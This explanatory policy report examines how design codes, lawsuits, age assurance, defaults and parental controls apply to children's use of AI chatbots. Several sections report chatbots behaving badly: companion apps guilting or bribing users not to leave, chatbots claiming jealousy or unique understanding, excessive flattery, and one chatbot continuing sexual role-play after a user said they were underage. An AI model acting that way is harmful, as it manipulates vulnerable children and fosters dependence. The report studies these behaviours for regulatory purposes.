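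Other harms develop slowly. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* considers these, according to Children of the Digital Age. A child might ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends and gradually stop talking to them, even though no single reply breaks a rule. The code forbids using children's data in ways that harm their wellbeing, and the ICO could argue that a company does this when it uses a child's past messages to keep the conversation going. This argument is reasonable, but the ICO would need evidence of harm, and researchers don't yet know how common such dependence is or what it leads to.

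5Rights is probably right that stronger enforcement should come first for a chatbot's memory, profiling of children and privacy settings, because the code already covers them and new legislation would take longer. The case for new rules is better for the content of private replies. None of the chatbot rules in the table deals mainly with how a company uses what a child tells it, so they would add to the code rather than replace it. 5Rights accepts that the government is closing gaps in AI regulation, and asks it to build in strong data protection.

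### Did lawsuits do more than codes?

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths seem to have changed chatbots faster than any design code has. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The same week, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a notice for users who had spent an hour on the service. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

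OpenAI followed a similar course. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released by the end of September. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death.

The Children's Code was already enforceable when both companies launched their chatbots in 2022. Neither launched with a strong age check, which suggests that the code had little influence on their original designs. COPPA did not require them to protect boys of 14 and 16.

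But the lawsuits don't fully explain Character.AI's largest change. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Garcia's lawsuit was a year old by then, but the FTC had opened its inquiry the previous month, California's governor had signed SB 243 about two weeks earlier, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports.

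The lawsuits also contributed to that political pressure. Garcia campaigned for SB 243 and testified to the Senate, and the Center for Humane Technology says that supporters of design codes added chatbots to their bills after the cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. Lawsuits and legislation are therefore compatible explanations.

The kind of change matters as well as its speed. OpenAI's first major product response was a set of parental controls, and Character.AI eventually shut children out of its main feature. Both choices make sense for a company worried about liability, because parental controls move some responsibility to parents and shutting children out removes the users who might sue. Under a design code, a company would have to do something harder and make a version of the product that is safe for a 15-year-old.

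Families are also unlikely to sue over less serious harms, such as a child sleeping badly or confiding too much in a chatbot. When they do sue, a settlement can leave the main question unanswered. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Internal documents from the cases that continue could show when each company decided on its changes, and whether its staff worried more about the courts, regulators or the press.

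## Can a chatbot tell that it is talking to a child?

A chatbot can nearly always tell that a user is under 13 if the child mentions their age, but it is much less reliable when the child only gives hints. Recognizing a child doesn't make the child safer unless the company has built something that acts on the information. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested five popular chatbots, and none stopped a chat with a user who had said they were under 13.

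### Four ways to find out

| Method | What the company learns | Main weakness for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Typed birthdate | The age the user chooses to give | A child can give a false one |
| Document or face check | The documented or probable age of the person being checked | Every adult has to take it, and a child may use the account later |
| Signal from a device or app store | An age band, such as under 13 or over 18 | Wrong if a child borrows the device or the family entered a false age |
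| Estimate from conversations and account activity | How likely the user is to be a minor | Takes time, and is least reliable near the age limit |

Birthdates and face scans work about as well for chatbots as they do for social media. A phone or app store could establish the user's age once and send each service only an age band, which would spare families repeated checks. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) supports using such signals where possible. Using them would also shift some of the work of checking ages from OpenAI to the companies that run the devices and stores.

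Estimating age from conversation is more promising for chatbots than for most other services, because people tell chatbots so much. A child who asks for help with fractions may mention a teacher, a school year or a bedtime. Purpose-built software can also sort children's speech into age groups fairly accurately, according to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026).

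### What the audit found

The audit covered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, although Google let them use Gemini through a parent-supervised account. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated chats without logging in.

The researchers wrote messages for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match each age. Explicit messages gave the child's age, birthday or school year. Implicit ones only hinted at it, such as a 7-year-old asking how much two dimes and three pennies make. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was. They ended every chat by requesting a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

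Some chats contained a single cue, while others contained six implicit cues followed by five explicit ones. The table shows how often the chatbots estimated that the user was under 13.

| Child's age | One explicit cue | One implicit cue | After six implicit cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

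In the longer chats, accuracy reached 99% once the explicit cues began. The 11-year-olds were hardest to identify from hints, probably because a 13-year-old might ask many of the same questions. The last column is based on only 15 chats for each age, so its figures are rough.

No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with imaginary children. In two chats, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult but didn't mention parental consent.

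*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* accuses the chatbots of "willful ignorance". They were more likely to estimate the ages of teenagers and adults than those of children who had only hinted at their age. Yet they used emojis, slang or other childish language in about 30% of replies to children and at most 5% of replies to older users. Meta AI wrote this way early in its chats with children, but estimated that the 5-year-olds were over 20 until they stated their age.

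There are more innocent explanations for these results. A language model often copies the style of the message it is answering, which it can do without estimating the user's age. A chatbot that assumes users are adults when it has little evidence of their age will also score well with adults and badly with children. The results can't show whether the companies intended this behavior.

The audit also couldn't test systems that depend on an account's history, because the researchers never logged in. They didn't check what content the chatbots would provide, either. According to OpenAI's May 2026 blueprint for Europe, logged-out users get a more protective version of ChatGPT by default. If that was already true during the audit, ChatGPT may have given these imaginary children some protection without blocking them.

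### Why recognising a child doesn't lead to action

The software that writes a chatbot's replies is usually separate from the software that controls the user's account settings, so the language model can write "since you're 9" without changing anything else. To protect the child, the company has to add software that detects the stated age and then ends the chat or switches the account to safer settings.

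Detecting a child is not technically difficult when the child states an age. Researchers built a demonstration chatbot on Google's Gemini 3 model and instructed it to keep a running estimate of the user's age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It blocked the imaginary child in 59 of 60 chats containing one explicit cue. With one implicit cue, it blocked 6 of 72, and all six were meant to be 5-year-olds. In the longer chats, it blocked every child before the fourth age check, based only on hints. But the test used scripted messages, so it can't show how often the chatbot would shut out adults in ordinary use.

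Companies have some good reasons to be careful about blocking users who seem to be children. The person typing "I'm nine" may be a teacher testing the product or a novelist writing dialogue. An adult blocked by mistake might lose months of saved work.

COPPA's "actual knowledge" test also gives chatbot companies a reason not to check closely whether a user is a child. Under FTC guidance, a child announcing their age, for instance in a post, may be enough to meet the test. The audit argues that telling a chatbot your age should count too, and recommends that lawmakers clarify the rule.

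*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage. The chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact involving the user's character.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had objected to this kind of failure three years before the audit. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but had no way to check their age. It also didn't block users who said they were minors.

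In 2025 the Garante then fined Luka for the missing age checks, for failing to identify a valid legal basis for using people's data, and for an inadequate privacy notice. The case shows that a regulator can use ordinary data protection law to demand age checks from a chatbot company, and can do so quickly when it orders a company to stop. However, the Garante found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient.

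### What the companies do now

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system draws on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person discusses.

If the system predicts that a user is under 18, the user keeps the account, but OpenAI moves it to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, dangerous viral challenges and content promoting extreme dieting. An adult placed there by mistake can prove their age to Persona, an identity company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

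The best independent test of this system comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13, though some of its replies correctly gave the user's age as 13.

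A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on an account's history, and a few accounts can't establish an error rate. But OpenAI says it applies the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. A user's age is surely in doubt when the account is registered to a 19-year-old but the user claims to be 13.

OpenAI disputes the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active. That doesn't answer the criticism of age prediction, which is meant to work without a parent's involvement. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's media and receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates.

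OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, which puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and resented having to give more personal details to get out.

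Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s is more severe. The company told Fortune (2025) that the ban would take effect by 25 November 2025, after a transition that began with a two-hour daily limit. It planned to let minors make videos, stories and streams with its characters instead. To find minors, the company first analyses login information, activity on the service and signals from other companies, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Some users then have to show an identity document to Persona, which keeps it for a week.

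Google has tested a system in the United States that estimates whether someone is under 18 from their searches, YouTube viewing and the age of their account, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. Users it classes as minors get stricter protections. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. The suspension would also cover users who had given an adult's birthdate but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its age-prediction technology.

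Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18. In December 2025, it said that its software flagged users who said they were minors, that it disabled accounts once it confirmed that they belonged to minors, and that it was developing a way to detect subtler signs of age. A 16-year-old has more reason to hide their age from Claude than from OpenAI's chatbot, because Anthropic would disable their account, while OpenAI would move them to a restricted version.

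### Why half the flagged users could be adults

Even an accurate age-prediction system can misclassify many people. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and its age prediction is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults. It would correctly flag 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and miss the other 10,000. It would also wrongly flag 90,000 of the 900,000 adults, so half of the people it flagged would be adults.

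This happens because adults greatly outnumber minors. On a homework app with a million users, 40% of them minors, the same system would flag 360,000 minors and 60,000 adults, so only about one in seven flagged users would be an adult.

The company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The system gives each account a score for how likely the user is to be a minor, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts. The figures below are invented, like those above, and apply to the chatbot where 10% of users are minors.

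| Score needed to flag a user | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 20% |
| Medium | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| Low | 98,000 | 2,000 | 270,000 | 73% |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold protects another 8,000 minors but restricts another 180,000 adults. Many people would accept the low threshold if flagged adults lost only violent role-play and could get it back with a selfie, but few would if the company closed those adults' accounts.

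A company could therefore use a low threshold for switching on protections and a much higher one for closing accounts. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), which develops a method for spotting minors from their conversations, recommends that the result never trigger a high-stakes action by itself, and that doubtful cases get human review and a way to appeal.

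The trade-off also means that a single error rate can mislead. OpenAI could cut its reported 12% error rate to almost nothing by treating nearly everyone as a child. To judge the system, outsiders would also need to know the share of adults it wrongly flags as children at the same threshold. As with face scans, they would need separate figures for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

### The privacy cost

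To find the minors among its users, a company has to analyse everyone. In the example, 900,000 of the million users are adults. A chatbot company already processes each message to answer it, but age prediction produces new information about the person. It may also work better if the company keeps more of their history. The same methods could be used to infer someone's health or sexuality.

Predicting age from behaviour is also a form of profiling, which the Children's Code generally requires to be off by default for children. There is a reasonable case for an exception here, because the profile exists to protect the child. But the result would also be valuable for advertising, so the company should use it only to choose protections, and keep the age band rather than the evidence behind it.

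OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. That is defensible for a chatbot that offers sexual role-play, but harder to justify for one that only helps people write spreadsheets, because a minor it fails to identify faces much less danger.

### Safe treatment when the age is unknown

A company can avoid much of the problem of identifying children by giving everyone a version suitable for children until they prove they are adults. The Children's Code and California's law already allow this. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks European legislators to require a more protective version whenever a company can't tell with enough confidence whether a user is under 18. This default would also protect children who haven't logged in.

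How much the safe version inconveniences adults depends on what it leaves out. Most people who want a recipe or help with a letter would not notice the difference. Someone writing a violent novel would, and so might an adult with a frank question about drugs or sex. They would have to choose between a weaker product and showing their face or an identity document to a company like Persona.

Identifying a child helps only if the version the child then gets is safe. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", although the chatbot did refuse explicit sexual role-play. The reviewers found no difference in how it treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. A single version for all minors is simpler to run and doesn't require the company to tell a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old. But a version mild enough for the youngest will frustrate the oldest, who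 can most easily switch to another service.

*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, warns that restrictions could push children towards foreign services that ignore the law, or towards open models that run on their own computers. A child can replace a chatbot more easily than a social network, because there are no friends to leave behind, but losing it can still be distressing. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some users who relied on companion chatbots to cope with difficulties favoured limits on sexual content, but said that a sudden, total restriction took that help away. Restricting particular features would give such users less reason to leave than shutting them out.

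A safe default doesn't satisfy COPPA, however. A company that knows a user is under 13 needs a parent's consent to collect the child's data, even if the conversation is harmless. Without that consent, it must end the child's access. Mistaking an older user for a child therefore matters more than it would if the only result were a safer conversation.

### How far age assurance carries over

Document and face checks should work for chatbots as they do elsewhere, and they suit services that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. On a general chatbot, they would heavily burden a very large number of adults. Predicting age from conversation may add some protection by catching children who gave a false birthdate, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone. The chatbots in the audit rarely identified 11-year-olds from hints, and a 17-year-old is probably even harder to tell from an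 18-year-old.

It is better to start with a safe default for users of unknown age, and use age prediction as a second check on users who say they are adults. Regulators could also require companies to act when a user states an age under 18. A 9-year-old who gave their age would then no longer get the adult version, and an adult who wrote "I'm nine" as a joke would get a milder chatbot until they corrected it. Testers could check compliance in an afternoon by opening adult accounts, typing a child's age and seeing what changes.

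## Can rules on defaults, data and persuasive design govern a conversation?

Rules can govern the settings for a child's chatbot, such as whether it remembers what the child wrote yesterday. They can also ban a few recognisable tricks, such as begging a child not to leave. They are much less effective for the rest of the conversation, because the software writes a new reply each time, and a sentence that comforts one child may make another more dependent on the chatbot.

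### Which parts of a chatbot have a switch

On social media, a protective default usually controls who can contact a child or see their posts. In a chatbot, most of the risk comes from the product's own replies, so useful defaults limit what the product can do. A company can stop the chatbot from remembering earlier chats, tailoring its answers, speaking in a human voice or playing a romantic character. The company can also stop using a child's chats to train its models.

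Chatbot memory illustrates how well the five criteria for social media defaults apply to chatbots. To check that memory is off by default, a tester can open an account as a 14-year-old, mention a dog called Biscuit, and ask for the dog's name in a new chat the next day. A setting attached to the account also works on every device. A child who only wants homework help loses little when memory is off. But the default may not last, because the chatbot can suggest turning memory on just when the child wishes it remembered something. A rule on chatbot defaults should forbid such suggestions.

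Developers can adjust the tone of a chatbot's replies by degrees. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers turned a model's tendency to seek a relationship with the user up or down. The relationship-seeking versions left people feeling more understood, more reliant on the AI and more comfortable telling it personal things. Attachment peaked when the tendency was moderate. A regulator that banned only the most relationship-seeking chatbots might therefore leave companies free to use the tone that produces the most attachment.

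In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested whether children would accept a plainer style. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two written conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot told the pupil "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings.

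Among those who gave a preference or liked both equally, 67% of children and 53% of parents preferred the warm version, while 14% of children preferred the plain one. On average, children who chose the warm version were more anxious and had weaker family relationships than those who chose the plain one. The children most drawn to a warm chatbot may therefore be most at risk of relying on it.

The evidence is weak that a plain style would protect children with little loss of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues report that children found the two versions similarly helpful, but the warm version scored 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.9. That gap is wider than the one for trust, which the researchers did find statistically significant. The children were also reading someone else's conversation, and a child who is upset might abandon the plainer chatbot for a warmer one.

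Even if a company made the plain style its default for children, a regulator could not check this as it checks whether accounts are private by default. Two testers who send the same sad message may get different replies, and the tone may change over a long chat. The regulator would have to sample many conversations and decide how many bad replies to tolerate.

### What happens to a child's secrets

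The Children's Code's limit on collecting data is easy to apply to a sign-up form. A game doesn't need to know which school a child attends, so the form can leave that question out. The limit is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the child decides what to type and the chatbot can't give good advice about a quarrel without details of what happened.

Some children confide in chatbots. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Of those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 20% had shared photos of themselves or friends with it, and 12% had told it things they had told nobody else.

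Most children who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT began doing so after using it a few times (34%) or many times (35%), and only 9% did so from the start. A privacy notice at sign-up therefore comes too early to be much use. A short explanation when the child begins to confide would be more timely.

A company can't easily limit what children type, so the limits have to apply to what it does with their words. It can use those words in four ways, each of which it can switch off separately.

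| Use | What the company does | Possible default for children | What the child or others may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Keeps the conversation | Delete it after a fixed period | A record the child might want, or evidence after a tragedy |
| Memory | Brings details from one chat into later ones | Off, or limited to schoolwork | Help that takes account of earlier chats |
| Training | Uses the conversation to improve future models | Off | Nothing the child would notice |
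| Profiling | Infers what the child is like or will want | Off, except to estimate age | Some personalisation |

Deleting conversations quickly reduces what a hacker or a prying relative could find. But it would also destroy evidence like the saved conversations that families relied on when they sued Character.AI and OpenAI. One compromise would be to keep a locked copy for a limited time, for use only in safety investigations.

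Memory is harder to judge. For Internet Matters' *Me, Myself and AI research*, researchers posed as two children on ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI over 17 days. When one of these invented children discussed restrictive eating, the chatbot raised it again the next day. Such a follow-up could help if it encouraged the child to see a doctor, but it could also turn a passing worry into a daily topic. Switching memory off would prevent both outcomes.

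Training is the easiest of the four to switch off without harming the child, and the hardest to undo. A company can delete a transcript, but it can't easily remove one child's words from a finished model. Regulators can order the whole model deleted. In 2022, the FTC required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to delete algorithms built with improperly collected data. A regulator would hesitate to demand the same of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so it is better to set the default before training begins.

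A company can profile a user without the memory feature. From a single chat, it could infer that a girl is anxious about her weight and use that to choose her adverts. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts and posts, though not at first in the UK or the EU.

The Children's Code's default against profiling suits this problem, but it needs a clearer boundary for chatbots. A chatbot that simplifies an explanation because a child seems lost has inferred something about the child, and banning such inferences would make it a worse tutor. A workable rule would let the chatbot use the inference in its reply but forbid the company from reusing it for adverts, feeds or messages that draw the child back. Outsiders can test a chatbot's memory by talking to it, but they would need access to the company's systems to check for those three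 uses.

### When the nudge is a sentence

A regulator can name visible features such as autoplay and streaks (rewards for using an app every day), and a tester can check whether they have been removed. In a chatbot, the pressure to stay may come from flattery, a claim to have missed the child, or a plea not to go. The standard on nudges in the Children's Code concerns data, so it doesn't clearly cover a plea to keep talking.

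De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. Their program chatted briefly on six popular apps and said goodbye a total of 1,200 times. The researchers classed 37% of the replies as manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, while others offered a reason to stay, such as a secret or a selfie.

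They then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure probably exaggerates the practical effect, because someone who has said goodbye would normally write very little. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed.

The experiments didn't include children, and the audit used brief chats with no shared history. Herbert and colleagues offer some evidence on children, though it depends on their memory and interpretation. Among Australian children who had used AI assistants or companions:

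- 8% said one had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop;
- 5% said one had suggested that only it really understood them;
- 4% said one had suggested they wouldn't be okay without it;
- 3% said one had claimed to be jealous of time they spent with friends or family.

Some children may have counted an ordinary follow-up question, such as an offer to make a quiz, as an attempt to keep them talking. The jealousy and the claims of special understanding are harder to explain this way.

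Pleas not to leave are the best candidates for a ban. A regulator can define them fairly precisely and repeat the goodbye test to see whether a company has stopped them. A rule against claiming to be human is also easy to test, if it specifies what a chatbot must say when a child asks sincerely during a role-play. Claimed feelings are harder to regulate, because "I'm proud of you" can be manipulative or merely polite, but the plain version in Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that a chatbot can be supportive without them.

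Flattery is the hardest to regulate. Telling a discouraged 12-year-old that their essay opens well is good teaching if it is true. A tester would have to read the essay to decide whether the praise was flattery. A law can require companies to avoid excessive praise, but testers would have to judge many examples to determine whether companies comply.

Regulators can build on existing guidance. British guidance on AI products for schools covers implied emotions, personal relationships, flattery and prolonged use, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation*. The article also cites a June 2026 recommended practice from the engineering body IEEE on AI that imitates empathy. The article's author chaired the group that wrote the recommendation, so he has an interest in promoting it, but the existing wording would still save legislators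 work.

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that advertising rewards companies for making users dependent. But De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbye messages also made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others, and that these effects were strongest for needy and coercive messages. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but much less reason to avoid gentle ones that users don't resent.

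### Do children become dependent on chatbots?

Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) deals with harms that develop over many conversations. According to Children of the Digital Age's summary, a chatbot may seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. A default setting can switch off most of the adaptation, but the attention and reassurance are in the replies, and many children would welcome both.

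In the British survey by Internet Matters, half of the vulnerable children who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend, and almost a quarter said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to. The survey counted children as vulnerable if they had a special educational need or a physical or mental health condition. These figures show how much chatbots matter to some children, but not that chatbots caused their isolation.

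*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* grouped teen-relevant Reddit posts about companion chatbots into 53 topics. The posts describe people using chatbots for support and to rehearse relationships, but also neglecting friends and schoolwork. People who post about overreliance are likely to be struggling with it, so the posts can't show how common it is.

Longer studies have had conflicting results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, in turn, lower wellbeing. The study didn't assign people to use the app, so something else, such as the end of a friendship, may have caused both the chatbot use and the lower wellbeing.

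In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is good evidence that not everyone who tries a companion chatbot gets hooked, but weaker evidence about lonely people who seek one out, because the researchers chose who got the chatbot.

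On this evidence, dependence is a serious problem for some users but probably not for most. Regulators can't yet say how many children are affected, or which of them would have been just as isolated without a chatbot.

### Would mandatory breaks help?

Britain's planned breaks for under-18s respond to a common worry about chatbots that encourage longer conversations. In DSIT's consultation, 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on such chatbots. There seems to be no published trial of breaks in chatbots, so the case for breaks depends on indirect evidence.

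Long sessions may not be the best sign of dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent. Those who felt dependent used chatbots more often than the others, and their use had grown more. Session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups. A child who opens a chatbot 20 times a day for five minutes would never reach an hourly break, despite 100 minutes of use a day.

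The study covers only young adults and general-purpose chatbots. People may also misjudge their own dependence. Milton and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer use predicted more loneliness and emotional dependence, so total time may matter even if the length of each session doesn't. A daily limit would address total time better than a break, but it would also cut off a child revising for an exam.

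Breaks have a better chance of protecting sleep. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user admitted to talking to a character at night "when I should be asleep", though others reported no harm. A break at midnight gives such a user a point to stop, while one at four in the afternoon may only interrupt homework. In the British family pilots, too, a night-time curfew caused less trouble than a short daily limit.

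Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do less than legislators hope, because people who deliberately seek one out usually know what it is. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that such reminders could increase distress in people who are already isolated. Being told that their only confidant isn't real might upset them without giving them anyone else to talk to.

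This argument has not been tested directly, and a one-line notice could still help an 11-year-old who believes the chatbot is a person. The app should display any such notice outside the conversation. If a romantic character tells the child to take a break, the child may take it as rejection, and if the character adds that it will be waiting, the message gives the child another reason to return.

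### What should a parent be able to see?

The parental controls OpenAI released in September 2025 let a parent link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. The parent can set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and can turn off memory, voice mode, image generation and training on the teenager's chats. The parent can't read the conversations. If the teenager ends the link, the parent gets a notice.

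The system also looks for signs that a teenager is in acute distress. Human reviewers check what it flags, and OpenAI may then alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Social media defaults have no close equivalent, because a setting such as a private account works without anyone interpreting what a child meant.

There is little public evidence on how many families link accounts or how often the alerts miss a child in danger. Parents in the family pilots had trouble with controls, which is a reason for caution about linked accounts. A teenager can also avoid the link by opening another account or using another company's chatbot.

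False alarms are a worse problem for alerts than for age prediction because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts, and 100 of them are in serious danger in a given week. A system that catches 90% of those 100, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, would flag 90 teenagers correctly and 999 by mistake. Only about one flag in 12 would point to a real emergency. Reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but strangers would then read teenagers' private messages, and each check would delay the warning.

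Alerts also conflict with a child's need to talk in confidence. In the Australian survey, 29% of teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse and had used AI tools had told them secrets, compared with 10% of straight teenagers. About a quarter had told an AI tool their sexuality. Only 86 sexually diverse teenagers answered, so these figures are rough. An alert that gave the reason for a teenager's distress could reveal their sexuality to a hostile parent, and in an abusive home, an alert could go to the person causing the distress.

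Yet if a system never told anyone, some children would have only a chatbot to turn to in an emergency. Childline, a British helpline, keeps what children say private unless it believes that someone is in serious danger. A chatbot company could copy that rule, explain it before a child confides in the chatbot, and keep any alert brief. It could also let teenagers name a trusted adult other than a parent to receive alerts. Some parents would want to be told more, but teenagers would have less reason to hide their most serious problems.

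### A conversation late at night

Suppose Amy, a 14-year-old in Leeds, uses a general-purpose chatbot that has her correct age. Her father has linked his account but hasn't set quiet hours.

| Time | What happens | What protects her | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.30pm | Amy asks for help with a history essay | The Children's Code requires high privacy settings and no profiling by default | Little |
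| 11.15pm | She writes that she feels low and has no friends | The code limits how the company uses this | The Online Safety Act probably doesn't cover a private reply written without a web search, and no rule sets its tone |
| 11.40pm | She reveals a family secret | Defaults against memory and training, if the company has them | The company may still keep the conversation |
| 12.20am | She says goodnight, and the chatbot asks her to stay | Possibly nothing | The code's nudge standard concerns data, and Britain's mandatory breaks aren't in force |
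| 12.45am | She writes that she doesn't want to wake up | The company's own crisis response, and perhaps an alert to her father | The system may miss the message, or her father may be asleep |
| 4pm the next day | The chatbot asks whether she feels better | A default against memory would prevent this | No setting can determine whether the question would help her |

Amy has less protection by 12.45am, when she needs it more. The rules on data still apply, but her safety then depends mainly on what the chatbot writes and whether an adult responds.

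Current and planned time rules wouldn't help much either. Under California's law, the chatbot would remind Amy to take a break at least every three hours, but this conversation has lasted only two and a quarter hours. Britain's planned overnight default covers social media for 16- and 17-year-olds, so it applies to neither Amy nor the chatbot.

A mandatory break at 12.20am might have let her go to bed, but one at 12.45am could have shut her out just after she said she might be suicidal. A rule on breaks therefore needs an exception for emergencies, in which the chatbot stays available, gives her a helpline and urges her to wake her father. Quiet hours from 11pm would have stopped the conversation before she mentioned feeling low, and she might then have slept or lain awake with nobody to tell.

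With an adult's birthdate on her account, Amy could have lost most of this, probably including the link to her father.

### What children would lose

Talking might also make Amy feel better. In the Australian survey, 85% of children who had used AI tools said the tools had made them feel something positive, and 47% something negative. The negative feelings included confusion (36%) and worry (20%), so not all of them are signs of harm. Children with disabilities were more likely than others to feel annoyed or angry, but also to feel liked, valued or accepted.

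The best evidence of an emotional benefit comes from *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial of a chatbot built to help people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. After seven days, one session had reduced distress more than filling in questionnaires alone, but the advantage was smaller after a month. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a friend or a counsellor, and a single session with a clear purpose is very different from months of nightly conversation.

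Privacy is part of the appeal of AI companions for many young people. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that half of Britons aged 18 to 24 said they were comfortable discussing their mental health with a confidential AI companion, although only a quarter of young people said they trusted AI companions a good deal. A teenager who is ashamed of a problem may be willing to type it before they can say it aloud, which is a benefit if the chatbot then helps them tell someone.

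A rule that made children's chatbots refuse every emotional subject would remove this benefit and might not keep children safe. Pupils told Internet Matters that they had switched from specialised school chatbots to general ones because the general ones gave more useful answers. They would probably also switch if the child version of a chatbot stopped talking whenever they mentioned being sad.

How a company introduces a protection matters too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who were used to a companion's affection and were hurt when its behaviour changed. One told the companion they were "completely heartbroken". De Freitas and colleagues report similar grief among Replika users when the company removed erotic role-play. Protections are therefore kinder when they apply from the day a child starts using the product. If children are already attached, the company should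 explain the change in advance and direct them to human support.

### Which protections carry over

| Mechanism | Carries over | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Switching off memory, training, voice and romantic role-play | Tone: set a plainer style for children and test samples of replies | Deciding in advance what to write to an unhappy child |
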